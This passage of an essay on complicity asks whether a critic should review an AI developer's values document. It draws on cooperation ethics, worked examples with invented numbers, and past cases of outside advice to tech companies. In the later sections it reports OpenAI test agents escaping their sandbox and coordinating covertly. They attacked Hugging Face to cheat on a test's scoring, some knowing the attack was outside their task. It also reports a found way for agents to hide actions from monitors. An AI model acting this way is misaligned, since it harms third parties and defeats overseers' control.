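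The condition that there be no other way is demanding, and Feld may not meet it. Any developer could forget to define who counts as the company, and she could warn all of them in a published article without reviewing anyone's draft. To justify a private review on these grounds, she would need some reason to think that Larkfield wouldn't read the article or wouldn't act on it.

### Sharing the aim or only helping

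Catholic moral theologians have long distinguished formal cooperation, which means helping a wrongdoer while sharing their aim, from material cooperation, which means helping without sharing it. A locksmith who opens a safe for a gang because he wants a cut of the money cooperates formally. A petrol station attendant who fills the gang's car, suspecting what they are up to, cooperates materially.

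In this tradition, formal cooperation is always wrong. Material cooperation is permissible if the helper's own act isn't wrong in itself and she has a serious enough reason for it. She needs a stronger reason if the wrong is grave or her help is closely connected to it. Disliking the wrongful act does little to excuse someone who helps carry out the act itself.

This is stricter in one respect than the view of Lepora and Goodin, who think a shared purpose adds to the blame but a great enough good could still outweigh it. The difference matters for an adviser who has come to want Larkfield to win the race, perhaps because she thinks its rivals are worse. If racing is the wrong, a Catholic theologian would tell her to stop however much good she expected to do, whereas Lepora and Goodin's answer would depend on how much good that was.

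### Scoring the three advisers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the release scores 0.9 for badness. All three advisers act freely and knowingly, so each has a responsibility factor of 1. Lind's fee rises with Larkfield's sales, so she partly shares its purpose.

| Adviser | Contribution (CF) | Shared purpose (SP) | Blame (CB) |
|---|---|---|---|
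| Feld, who reviews the values | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Pratt, who clears the model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Lind, who improves reliability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.48 |

Feld scores low because the release would probably happen on the same day without her, and her correction makes it less dangerous. Her advice resembles Lepora's answer to the soldier, which affected how much damage he would do but probably not whether he would do any. Her score should rise if Larkfield is holding the model back until the document is good enough.

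Larkfield is waiting for Pratt's approval before it releases the model, so he would contribute a great deal by giving it. But he is also the only one of the three who can stop anything. If he reports that the model is dangerous and Larkfield releases it anyway, he has contributed little or nothing to the release, at least on Gardner's view. An honest pass is harder to judge, because Pratt would have tested for only one danger, biological weapons, and the model may have several others. He should probably refuse to let his result serve as a general clearance.

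Lind contributes less to this release than to the next one, which the extra sales will help to pay for. Most of her score comes from how Larkfield pays her. If it paid her a flat fee, her shared purpose might fall to zero and her blame to 0.18, even though the company would get the same advice.

Oddly, the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness. If the wrong were trivial and scored only 0.1, Pratt's blame would shrink to 0.05, while Lind would keep two-thirds of hers. That is too much blame for sharing the aims of someone who parks illegally, so shared purpose presumably has to count for less when the wrong is small. Lind would also score 0.3 if her advice had no effect, even though Lepora and Goodin say that someone who contributes nothing isn't complicit. The formula therefore makes sense only for people who have contributed something, and it is better for comparing advisers'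 blame than for measuring how much each one bears.

The accounts disagree most sharply about advice that Larkfield ignores. Gardner holds that the ignored adviser isn't complicit, while Kutz holds that she may still be accountable, provided she meant to do her part in the project. Lepora and Goodin's summary article *On complicity and compromise* (2017) falls somewhere in between because it includes contributions that are only potentially causal.

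They also disagree about whether an adviser with a good justification is complicit. Gardner was inclined to settle at least some questions of justification before calling anyone an accomplice, so he might say that if Feld was right to help, she was never complicit. Lepora and Goodin would say that she was complicit even though she did the right thing. This disagreement doesn't affect whether she should send the memo, but it may affect how she behaves afterwards, because someone who believes she has contributed to a wrong has a reason to acknowledge it and to keep looking for a way to stop contributing.

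### The tortured prisoner

Lepora had already defended complicity in a harder case. In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and Millum (2011) imagine that interrogators have beaten a prisoner badly and sent for a doctor. He may well die without expert treatment, but the doctor expects the interrogators to torture him again if he recovers. Codes of medical ethics forbid her to be complicit in torture but also require her to act in her patient's interests.

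Lepora and Millum say the doctor should ask the prisoner, because only he can decide whether survival is worth more torture. If he wants treatment, she should treat him, even though the torturers want this too. She assists them without sharing their aim, so her complicity is low. Lepora and Millum note that assistance and shared intention correspond to the Catholic ideas of material and formal cooperation. They compare her with another doctor who gives the same treatment because it is his job. He intends to carry out his orders to help the torturers, even if he protests that he never wanted any torture.

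Lepora and Millum argue that the doctors' motives matter, even though the interrogators get a patient fit for more torture from either one, because the doctors would act differently if circumstances changed. The doctor who treats for the prisoner's sake would stop if he asked her to. If she had to certify his fitness, she would mention the heart condition that might kill him and leave out the fears that his interrogators could exploit. Feld could apply the same test to herself. If she would comment on any passage Larkfield sent her, including ones where better wording would only help Larkfield sell the model, her disapproval of the company isn't affecting what she does.

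The comparison is hard to apply to anyone who advises for the money. By the reasoning in *The Tortured Patient*, Lind intends to help Larkfield even if she is paid a flat fee, because she earns it by helping. In the later book, the doctor who sells sedatives shares no purpose with his customer and is complicit only because he knowingly contributes. Lind would have to justify her work on either account, but a Catholic theologian would want to know which is right, because intending to help would be formal cooperation, which would rule the job out.

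Critics of this kind of argument say that a healer's role forbids any support for torture. Lepora and Millum answer that the same role forbids abandoning a patient, so appealing to it only restates the dilemma. Others might doubt that a man in a torturer's cell can make a free choice. Lepora and Millum reply that although his options are terrible, he can still think about which he prefers, and ignoring him would take away the little control he has left. They also give some weight to a doctor's personal integrity, but don't think it automatically outweighs other considerations.

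A more serious worry is that treatment keeps the torture going. The Hastings Center's *Bioethics and Torture* describes a humanitarian group that stopped treating detainees in Misrata, Libya, because their captors were bringing some of them only to make them fit for more interrogation. Lepora and Millum accept that a doctor should consider such effects, and that a boycott by doctors might limit a government's ability to torture, but they think the evidence for these wider benefits is usually too weak to justify leaving someone untreated. That seems right for a doctor who sees a prisoner once, but less convincing for an organisation that sees the same prisoners return, because the organisation has much better evidence of how the captors are using its treatment.

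They would nevertheless keep the absolute ban in the medical codes, partly because it gives doctors a rule to cite when they ought to refuse. But they want professional bodies to judge individual cases more leniently than the rule suggests. According to the review of Lepora and Goodin's book, some readers will probably find that book's similar approach "too liberal or too consequentialist", meaning that it lets good results excuse too much.

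The prisoner's case gives Feld only limited support. The doctor's patient is a victim of the wrong, needs help tonight and can say what he wants. Feld has no such patient, and she can't ask everyone Larkfield puts at risk. She can guess that nearly all of them would want her to close the gap in the document. It is much less clear that they would want Lind to make the model more reliable if the profits pay for a more dangerous one. The case does establish that complicity can be right when it clearly benefits the victims, but the benefit of advising an AI developer is often unclear.

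### "I believed it was beneficial"

Suppose Lind takes the job, and the extra sales pay for a model that later does terrible damage. She says she believed her work was beneficial. She might mean that she didn't realise reliability would bring in so much money, or that she didn't think Larkfield was doing anything wrong. Or she might mean that she knew the dangers and thought the accidents she prevented would outweigh them. That last claim is a justification rather than a plea of ignorance, and it depends on whether the evidence she had at the time supported her estimate.

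Even genuine ignorance does not always excuse someone. Lepora and Goodin hold a person responsible for what she "could and should have known", meaning facts that were possible to discover and worth the time and effort she ought to have spent on them. How much effort she should make presumably depends on the stakes. A technician doesn't need to investigate a company before fixing its printer, but Pratt should find out what Larkfield will do with his results before he tests a model for biological weapons.

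A person can be blamed for a sincere belief, as the mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them and sends it to sea full of emigrants, sincerely believing it is sound. It sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford held the man guilty of their deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The shipowner should have been suspicious of a belief that saved him the cost of repairs, and advisers should be suspicious of one that brings them a fee, early access to a model and a flattering invitation.

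Philosophers still disagree about what such a person is guilty of. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen, because he hasn't read the journal that would have warned him. He does what he thinks best when he treats the baby, and his mistake was not reading the journal beforehand. It isn't obvious whether he is to blame for the baby's blindness or only for failing to keep up with his reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes the debate about whether blame requires awareness of wrongdoing from the debate about whether responsibility for consequences requires foreseeing them.

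In *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen took the extreme position that we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. He argued that a person who acts from ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, that this blame must always trace back to a moment when she knowingly did wrong, and that we can rarely be confident there was such a moment. If Rosen is right, almost every well-meaning adviser escapes blame, and so may Clifford's shipowner if he never noticed that he was fooling himself. But Rosen's argument is about how to judge people afterwards, so it doesn't give Lind permission to skip the checks before she starts.

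The checks aren't difficult in her case. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. The researchers might reasonably say that they couldn't have foreseen this. Lind is working in 2026 and can't reasonably say that the commercial value of reliability is unforeseeable.

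Feld has a better excuse if her advice has an unforeseeable effect. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that models trained on her precise definition of who counts as Larkfield become harder for anyone else to correct, including the courts. If nobody could have known that in 2026, she isn't to blame for it. But if Larkfield sends her another draft after the discovery and she recommends the same wording, the excuse no longer applies, because she will know the effect she is contributing to.

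## Can advice from an opponent improve what a developer does?

Complicity can be justified by the good it does, at least for Lepora and Goodin, so Feld needs to know how much good her review would do. The case for doing it goes roughly like this:

1. Larkfield will go ahead whether or not she helps.
2. Larkfield lacks some knowledge that would make its model safer.
3. Feld has that knowledge.
4. Larkfield will follow her advice often enough to matter.
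5. Nobody else would give the advice as well.

These are claims about facts, and Feld could be right about four of them and still achieve nothing.

### Going ahead anyway

"They'll do it anyway" can mean that Larkfield will release this model without Feld's review, which is almost certainly true. It can also mean that somebody will build such models even if Larkfield closes. This second claim needs evidence about Larkfield's rivals, and Feld has to believe it only if she wants to defend the company's existence.

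People who know the companies disagree about why they keep developing AI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that it is wrong to think everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If Karnofsky is right, one developer's departure would do little to slow the others, because they want to carry on, but it would also be harder for them to claim they have no choice.

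People who believe the claim can also help to make it true. After Coxon's resignation, another Fortune article (2026) quoted a challenge to people who keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway". Larkfield can easily manage without one reviewer, but not without half its engineers. If Marta Lind and her fellow engineers decided together, they would have much less excuse than Feld for treating the next release as inevitable.

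### Ignorance or unwillingness

Feld has already found a specific mistake, which is the best kind of evidence that Larkfield lacks knowledge she can supply. But Larkfield's staff may have left "Larkfield" undefined on purpose, perhaps because the executives couldn't agree on a definition or didn't want to limit themselves. In that case they don't need a philosopher to point out the gap. Feld can find out by asking the employee what the word is supposed to mean.

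Developers may also be short of people rather than ideas. In 2023, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, wrote that AI developers often lacked the staff to create good internal policies. That is a reason for someone competent to help, but that person need not be Feld.

Developers are most likely to take advice that requires little sacrifice. Karnofsky hopes Anthropic can invent safety measures that require little enough sacrifice for its competitors to copy them. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is more pessimistic about measures that require a lot. Tom Reed reports him saying that none of the companies' chief executives want to hear the argument for acting alone.

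Defining who counts as Larkfield would require little of the company, unless an executive intends to exploit the ambiguity. Giving an outside body a veto over the document would be a large concession, and it would do far more to meet Feld's objection that nobody outside the company has a say. Her advice is therefore likely to work best on the faults that have least to do with her reasons for opposing Larkfield. If she does talk to earlier reviewers, she should ask mainly what happened to comments that would have delayed a release or lost Larkfield money. A warm thank-you and an invitation to review the next draft wouldn't be much evidence that Larkfield acts on such comments.

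### The next name on the list

Suppose Larkfield's document, as drafted, would lead to 50 units of harm. Feld has a 50% chance of finding the mistake responsible, Larkfield has a 40% chance of accepting her correction, and training on the corrected text has a 50% chance of changing how the model behaves. Multiplying these gives her a 10% chance of preventing the harm, so her review prevents 5 units of harm on average.

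If Feld declines, her admiring colleague does the review instead. He has a 40% chance of finding the mistake, and the other two chances stay the same, so his review has an 8% chance of preventing the harm and is worth 4 units. Feld's review is worth 5 units, so her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if she does the review and what happens if she doesn't, is 1 unit.

The same correction applies to the costs. Either review might make the model slightly easier to sell, and that cost cancels out if both would do so equally. Reputation may not cancel out, because a known critic's name in the acknowledgements probably impresses people more than an admirer's does. With some invented costs added, the sums look like this:

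| | Feld, thanked by name | Feld, unnamed | Her colleague, thanked by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Commercial help | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reputation lent | −3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

If Larkfield thanks Feld by name, her review still does some good, but 1.5 units less than her colleague's would, so accepting makes things worse. An adviser who looked only at her own column would miss this. If Feld keeps her name out of it, accepting makes things better by 1.5 units.

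The answer also depends heavily on guesses about the colleague. If his chance of preventing the harm is 4% instead of 8%, his total falls to 0.5 and Feld should accept even if Larkfield names her. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a few percentage points. A full calculation would also have to include what each would do with the time saved, since Feld might write the article warning every developer about the gap while her colleague might take a holiday.

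*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023; last substantially updated August 2024) argues that replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway, is a weak excuse for harmful work. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, so they may do more harm if the work is harmful. A larger supply of good applicants also lets the company do more work. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much.

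That last point seems right about hiring in general, but Feld knows who would replace her and has read his work. Whatever she decides about him, she has to be consistent. If Lind says that someone else would have made the model more reliable anyway, she can't also take full credit for the accidents that reliability prevents.

### Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 after almost seven years, much of which he spent writing about the dangers of AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. Larkfield wants similar help from Feld, except that Carlsmith would be an employee.

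Anthropic is his new employer, yet he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology it and similar companies are building will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could well play an important part in this. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he says, no company now trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be allowed to do so. In his view, neither medical nor economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might do it instead, and he notes that people also abuse this argument when what they want is "to be part of the action".

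Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading developer can study frightening behaviour in the most advanced models, publish what it finds, set an example for the industry and argue credibly for regulation. He feels worse about the present world when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits he is less sure than he would like, and that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when that would cripple it commercially.

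So far this doesn't help Feld, who has a much lower opinion of Larkfield. But Carlsmith says his view of Anthropic's overall effect isn't decisive, provided his own work there does good. He knows people working on AI safety at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

Carlsmith says in a footnote that a recruit usually strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm, but a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. For example, a safety inspector in an illegal fireworks factory may save lives, even though the factory shouldn't exist. He says people have to examine such cases one by one, correcting for their own biases and taking time-tested rules of thumb into account.

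Carlsmith accepts that whether the job is permissible is a further question, which good results may not settle. He also mentions theories of rational choice on which a person should consider how her decision is correlated with other people's, or act on the policy she would have chosen before she knew her own situation. Suppose Larkfield sends the same email to thirty critics who reason much as Feld does. Each review might do a little good, but if they all accept, Larkfield can print the names of thirty opponents who agreed to help it. A critic who treats her decision as a choice for all thirty has a stronger reason to refuse than one who considers only her own review.

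This reasoning doesn't apply to the admiring colleague, who will say yes whatever the thirty critics do. Carlsmith makes a similar point about companies in another footnote. Some people think that each developer should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, which would mean dropping out of the race. He replies that some competitors would continue regardless, so Anthropic can't treat its decision as if it settled theirs.

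Carlsmith doesn't claim to have resolved these questions. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that certain people he knows are right to work at AI companies, and concludes that a company's harmfulness doesn't by itself show that nobody should work there. That conclusion is modest and probably correct, but the intuition is weaker evidence than he suggests, because most people think well of their friends' work.

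He raises a more practical doubt, that most of the danger from AI escaping human control may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Building a model that obeys "do not take over the world" is harder than writing the instruction. He gives this objection some weight but thinks the job is worth trying. The objection applies less to the gap Feld has found, because the danger there is a model that perfectly obeys the wrong executives.

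Carlsmith wrote his post partly so that people wouldn't mistake his move to Anthropic for full approval, and he negotiated some freedom to keep publishing. He said he would leave if he came to think he had made a mistake. When he spoke at Yale Law School in March 2026, he was still at Anthropic and had helped write Claude's constitution.

### The dispute over safety jobs

Others think that people who join AI companies to make them safer do harm, however good their intentions. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, made this argument about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2024, and gave four reasons:

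- Safety researchers can't keep pace. They are looking for general ways to contain models while other engineers keep making those models more complex and connecting them to more of the world.
- Safety work helps the companies commercially. Methods for inspecting and controlling a model also help to turn it into a product, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas.
- Competition changes the job. Managers can order a safety researcher to do work she never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues may change her views.
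- Safety work lends the companies a good reputation, which they can use to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

80,000 Hours lists jobs at these companies, and one of its staff replied under the post. The charity disagreed that safety research there was harmful on balance. It thought working at one could be the best career step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety.

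Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns down the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still get the good publicity. A company's beliefs also depend partly on who works there, so he thought even jobs that make models more powerful were probably worth taking. Managers can easily dismiss warnings from the safety team, but they might listen to a frightened ordinary engineer.

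Remmelt answered that it is a mistake to treat this as an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community might turn against the work. He would rather the companies had to hire less talented people whom nobody trusted. This answers the replaceability argument, because a boycott changes who the substitutes are, but only if enough people join. He was also annoyed that many people who used the job board probably never read the charity's warnings, and he asked the charity to put them next to the listings.

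There is evidence for and against the claim about commercial help. 80,000 Hours itself gives the example of training on human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, which made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. It guesses that much of this kind of research still reduces risk overall, but says experts disagree sharply about which research does. Remmelt's argument is convincing for Lind's work on reliability but much less so for Feld's review, because few customers will choose a model for how it defines who counts as the company.

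Two of the other complaints also apply to her only weakly. Larkfield can't reassign someone it doesn't employ, and a precise definition doesn't have to change as the model grows, although she may have to recheck it in every new draft. The complaint about reputation applies more strongly, because Larkfield can use her name without giving her any influence.

Neither side has adopted the other's position. In September 2025 Remmelt argued that Anthropic's founders, first at OpenAI and then at their own company, had shortened the time left to prepare for powerful AI by more than their later safety work could make up for. 80,000 Hours has become somewhat more cautious. In 2023 it said the leading companies seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". By its 2024 update it was more worried about people working for them and called the argument that most jobs there speed up dangerous technology "very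 powerful". That summer it also restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

The 2024 text was still on the 80,000 Hours website in September 2026, with the verdict "it's complicated", but the charity has otherwise put more effort into AI. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026), it announced that it would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its *What should you do next?* tells staff at the leading AI companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon". Some of the people it gives as examples of using that influence had left OpenAI to do so.

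### The Sullivan Principles

The best-known attempt to remedy a wrong by cooperating with companies that profited from it took place in apartheid South Africa. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and soon publicly urged the company to leave South Africa, but it stayed. In 1977 he changed his approach and published a code of conduct for American firms operating there. Twelve large companies signed it at once, and well over a hundred eventually did.

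The original code's six principles required signatories to desegregate their canteens, toilets and workplaces, treat all employees fairly, and give equal pay for equal work. Signatories also had to train black workers for skilled jobs, promote more of them into management, and improve employees' housing, schooling and health care. Some of this went against South African law or custom. In 1984 Sullivan also demanded that companies work to end the apartheid laws. A consulting firm, Arthur D. Little, graded the signatories every year, mostly using information the companies supplied.

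Those reports described widespread desegregation of workplaces and a lot of spending on schools and housing, but white employees still held the great majority of management jobs. In *Decoding Corporate Camouflage* (1980), Elizabeth Schmidt argued that even full compliance would not address the main problem. American companies employed only about one in a hundred of the country's black workers, while their oil, computers and vehicles helped keep the state running. S. Prakash Sethi and Oliver Williams were more favourable in *Economic Imperatives and Ethical Values in Global Business* (2000), crediting the programme with real gains for employees and their communities, but not with bringing down apartheid.

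It is hard to know how many of those gains would have happened without the code. South Africa legalised black trade unions in 1979, employers were short of skilled workers, and European governments had a code of their own. Shareholders, universities and American cities were also threatening to sell their shares, so companies had reasons to improve that had little to do with Sullivan's advice.

In 1985 Sullivan said he would call for American companies to leave South Africa unless its government abolished apartheid within two years. When the deadline passed in 1987, Nelson Mandela was still in prison and black South Africans still couldn't vote for the national parliament. Sullivan said the code had done a great deal for workers but had not ended apartheid. He called on American companies to leave within nine months and on the US government to impose a trade embargo.

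Defenders of the code reply that thousands of people got better jobs, training and schools, and that these were worth having even if apartheid survived. They also point out that the voluntary code helped to produce a law, since Congress made similar standards compulsory in 1986 for American firms with more than 25 employees in South Africa. Withdrawal, meanwhile, did not always shut a business down. When General Motors left, it sold its South African business to local managers, who kept making cars.

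Critics answer that the code gave companies a respectable reason to stay and universities a reason to keep their shares, while the state collected taxes from good and bad employers alike. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s after strikes, uprisings, sanctions and the end of the Cold War, and nobody can say with much confidence how much the code delayed or hastened its end.

The defenders are probably right about the code's effect on workers, and the critics about its effect on apartheid. The companies could desegregate a canteen but couldn't give anyone the vote, and the code mostly measured what they did in their own workplaces. Feld would be in a similar position if Larkfield accepted only her small corrections. Sullivan also had an advantage over most advisers because he said in advance what would count as failure and when he would give up. His call for the companies to leave carried more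 weight because he had spent ten years trying the alternative.

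## What happened when advisers and dissenters tried to change AI companies?

Feld's case for reviewing the draft depends on Larkfield following her advice often enough to matter. Other people have tried to change technology companies, some from outside and some as employees. To learn from their attempts, she needs to know who they were, what powers they had, what they asked for, what the company did, and what it would probably have done without them. The last of these is a guess in every case. Most of these people also had a higher opinion of the company than Feld has of Larkfield, and wanted it to keep promises it had already made.

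### Google's council and Google's critic

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on difficult AI issues such as facial recognition. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They planned to meet four times that year and could recommend anything, but they couldn't stop a product.

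The council never recommended anything. One member withdrew within days, and more than two thousand Google employees signed a petition asking the company to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google instead dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. Google's products would almost certainly have been the same without the council. The employees had no advisory role, but they could cause problems for managers, and they got Google to reverse its decision in about a week.

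As co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru could choose what to study, but Google reviewed its researchers' papers before publication. In 2020 she wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They warned that these models used a lot of energy, picked up prejudices from the web and produced fluent text that people could mistake for a sign of understanding. They urged developers to weigh these problems before building bigger models.

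Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and offered to agree on a date to leave if the company wouldn't meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Thousands of people signed a letter of protest, and in February 2021 Google changed how it reviewed sensitive papers and handled departures. That month it also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

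The paper came out in March 2021. Without Gebru's departure, it would probably still have been published, but far fewer people would have read it. Google went on to build much bigger models, so her departure seems to have spread her warning about large models without changing the company's decision to build them. Google's ethics team also lost both its leaders.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police. It doesn't build general-purpose AI, but its ethics board lasted about four years and left a much fuller record than Google's council. The board had a dozen members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. They could tell the public what they thought. Axon had committed to consulting them, but it could reject their advice and sometimes did.

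For a while, Axon often listened to its ethics board. In 2019 it announced that it wouldn't put facial recognition on its body cameras. It also gave up a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. The members also took credit for a panel of community leaders that Axon set up to comment on its products, and for the company's support for laws on licence plate readers.

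Some of this might have happened without the advisers. Facial recognition worked badly on shaky body-camera footage in 2019, and San Francisco had just banned its own police from using it, so Axon gave up little by waiting. The social media tool is better evidence of their influence, because Axon had already built it.

In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of a Taser-armed drone for police to use in situations where they might otherwise fire a gun. Members had considered the proposal for more than a year, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Then a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop armed drones to station in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras streaming from the surrounding area. The board had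 never considered this use, and its members had pleaded with Axon not to announce it.

Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. They explained in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always known they were only advisers, but that Axon had now bypassed them altogether. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one who had supported it must have resigned too.

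Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the Taser drone project a few days after defending it as a way to save lives (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose litigation director was among the nine board members who resigned, thanked the board and the people who had protested online. Axon might have paused because of the protests alone, although nine experts resigning after a year of study must have made the plan much harder to defend.

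Despite the pause, Axon had not accepted the board's view. It was still pushing the idea when the former members published their reasons for the vote in Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, and in 2023 it bought a company that makes military drones. By then the nine had given up their early access to Axon's plans, which they had valued because it let them warn the public and lawmakers.

### Six days inside OpenAI

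In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack software. Some of them escaped their test environment and attacked the site Hugging Face. During the crisis that followed, OpenAI let in three outside investigators. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the assessor METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit.

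The investigators could request data, question OpenAI's researchers and publish a report, but they couldn't compel anyone to give them anything. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, though the investigators could say whether a redaction had removed something important. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

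Before the inquiry, METR publicly called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and to judge whether a developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It accepted that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI agreed to a much narrower set of seven questions, one of which it added itself. The questions covered what the agents had done and how they had reasoned, but not how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

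In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Mostly they seemed to want to find out how the test would be scored so that they could cheat on it. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task, but did it anyway.

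The investigators are frank about what they couldn't check:

- They couldn't query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- They couldn't examine how agents broke into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- They couldn't read more than a thousand enormous transcripts themselves, so they relied on the error-prone AI agents that Greenblatt complained about.
- They couldn't rule out that those AI agents had misled them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack.

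They also admit that a non-financial pressure affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again, although they stand by their conclusions. Feld should expect similar pressure if she hopes to see Larkfield's next draft.

A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators. He wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the American agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. The complaint is fair, but the investigators did get more access than OpenAI first offered. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. After the investigators wrote up what was missing from their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, so they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts instead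 of 285.

It is harder to say whether advisers and dissenters changed how OpenAI runs its models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter isolation for its tests and tighter limits on internet access. It said it would no longer train or test its strongest models with software tools unless another system monitored their reasoning. Staff who receive a severe alert should now stop the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false.

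Several such changes were public on 18 August, eight days before the investigators' report, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators could still have influenced them, because they had already finished their last visit and given OpenAI earlier drafts. But OpenAI's security staff had connected its agents to the attack by 20 July, before the three investigators arrived, and the inquiry didn't cover remedies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack and to the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra. OpenAI would probably have made most of these changes without the investigators.

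Without the inquiry, though, the public would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what its agents did. Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, called the report a shock and resigned days later, issuing the warning that caused so much public alarm. The investigators may therefore have affected the industry more through the report's readers than through what they told OpenAI.

### A flaw found and fixed

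METR and Redwood also took part in a less well-known review that produced a clearer result. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but an escort accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they worked on stayed in the building.

METR and Redwood found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors, and a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security limits. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood hadn't verified this when they announced the results in October. If OpenAI's claim is true, this is about as close as the public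 record comes to showing that outside advice directly improved a developer's safeguards.

OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system and might have found the flaws itself. But it hadn't found them in the version it was using, so the review probably at least got them fixed sooner. OpenAI also had good reason to want a monitor that worked, and nobody was asking it to delay a product or share control.

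The public learned very little about any of this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. If they hadn't negotiated that summary, the public would not have known about an apparent success for outside advice.

### Comments on Claude's constitution

The seventeen outsiders whom Anthropic thanks in Claude's constitution did almost exactly what Larkfield wants Feld to do. They could change the text only by persuading Anthropic. The acknowledgments don't include what each of them asked for or which suggestions Anthropic took, so readers can't tell whether the bishop changed a whole page or nothing, or whether Anthropic would have written the same text without him.

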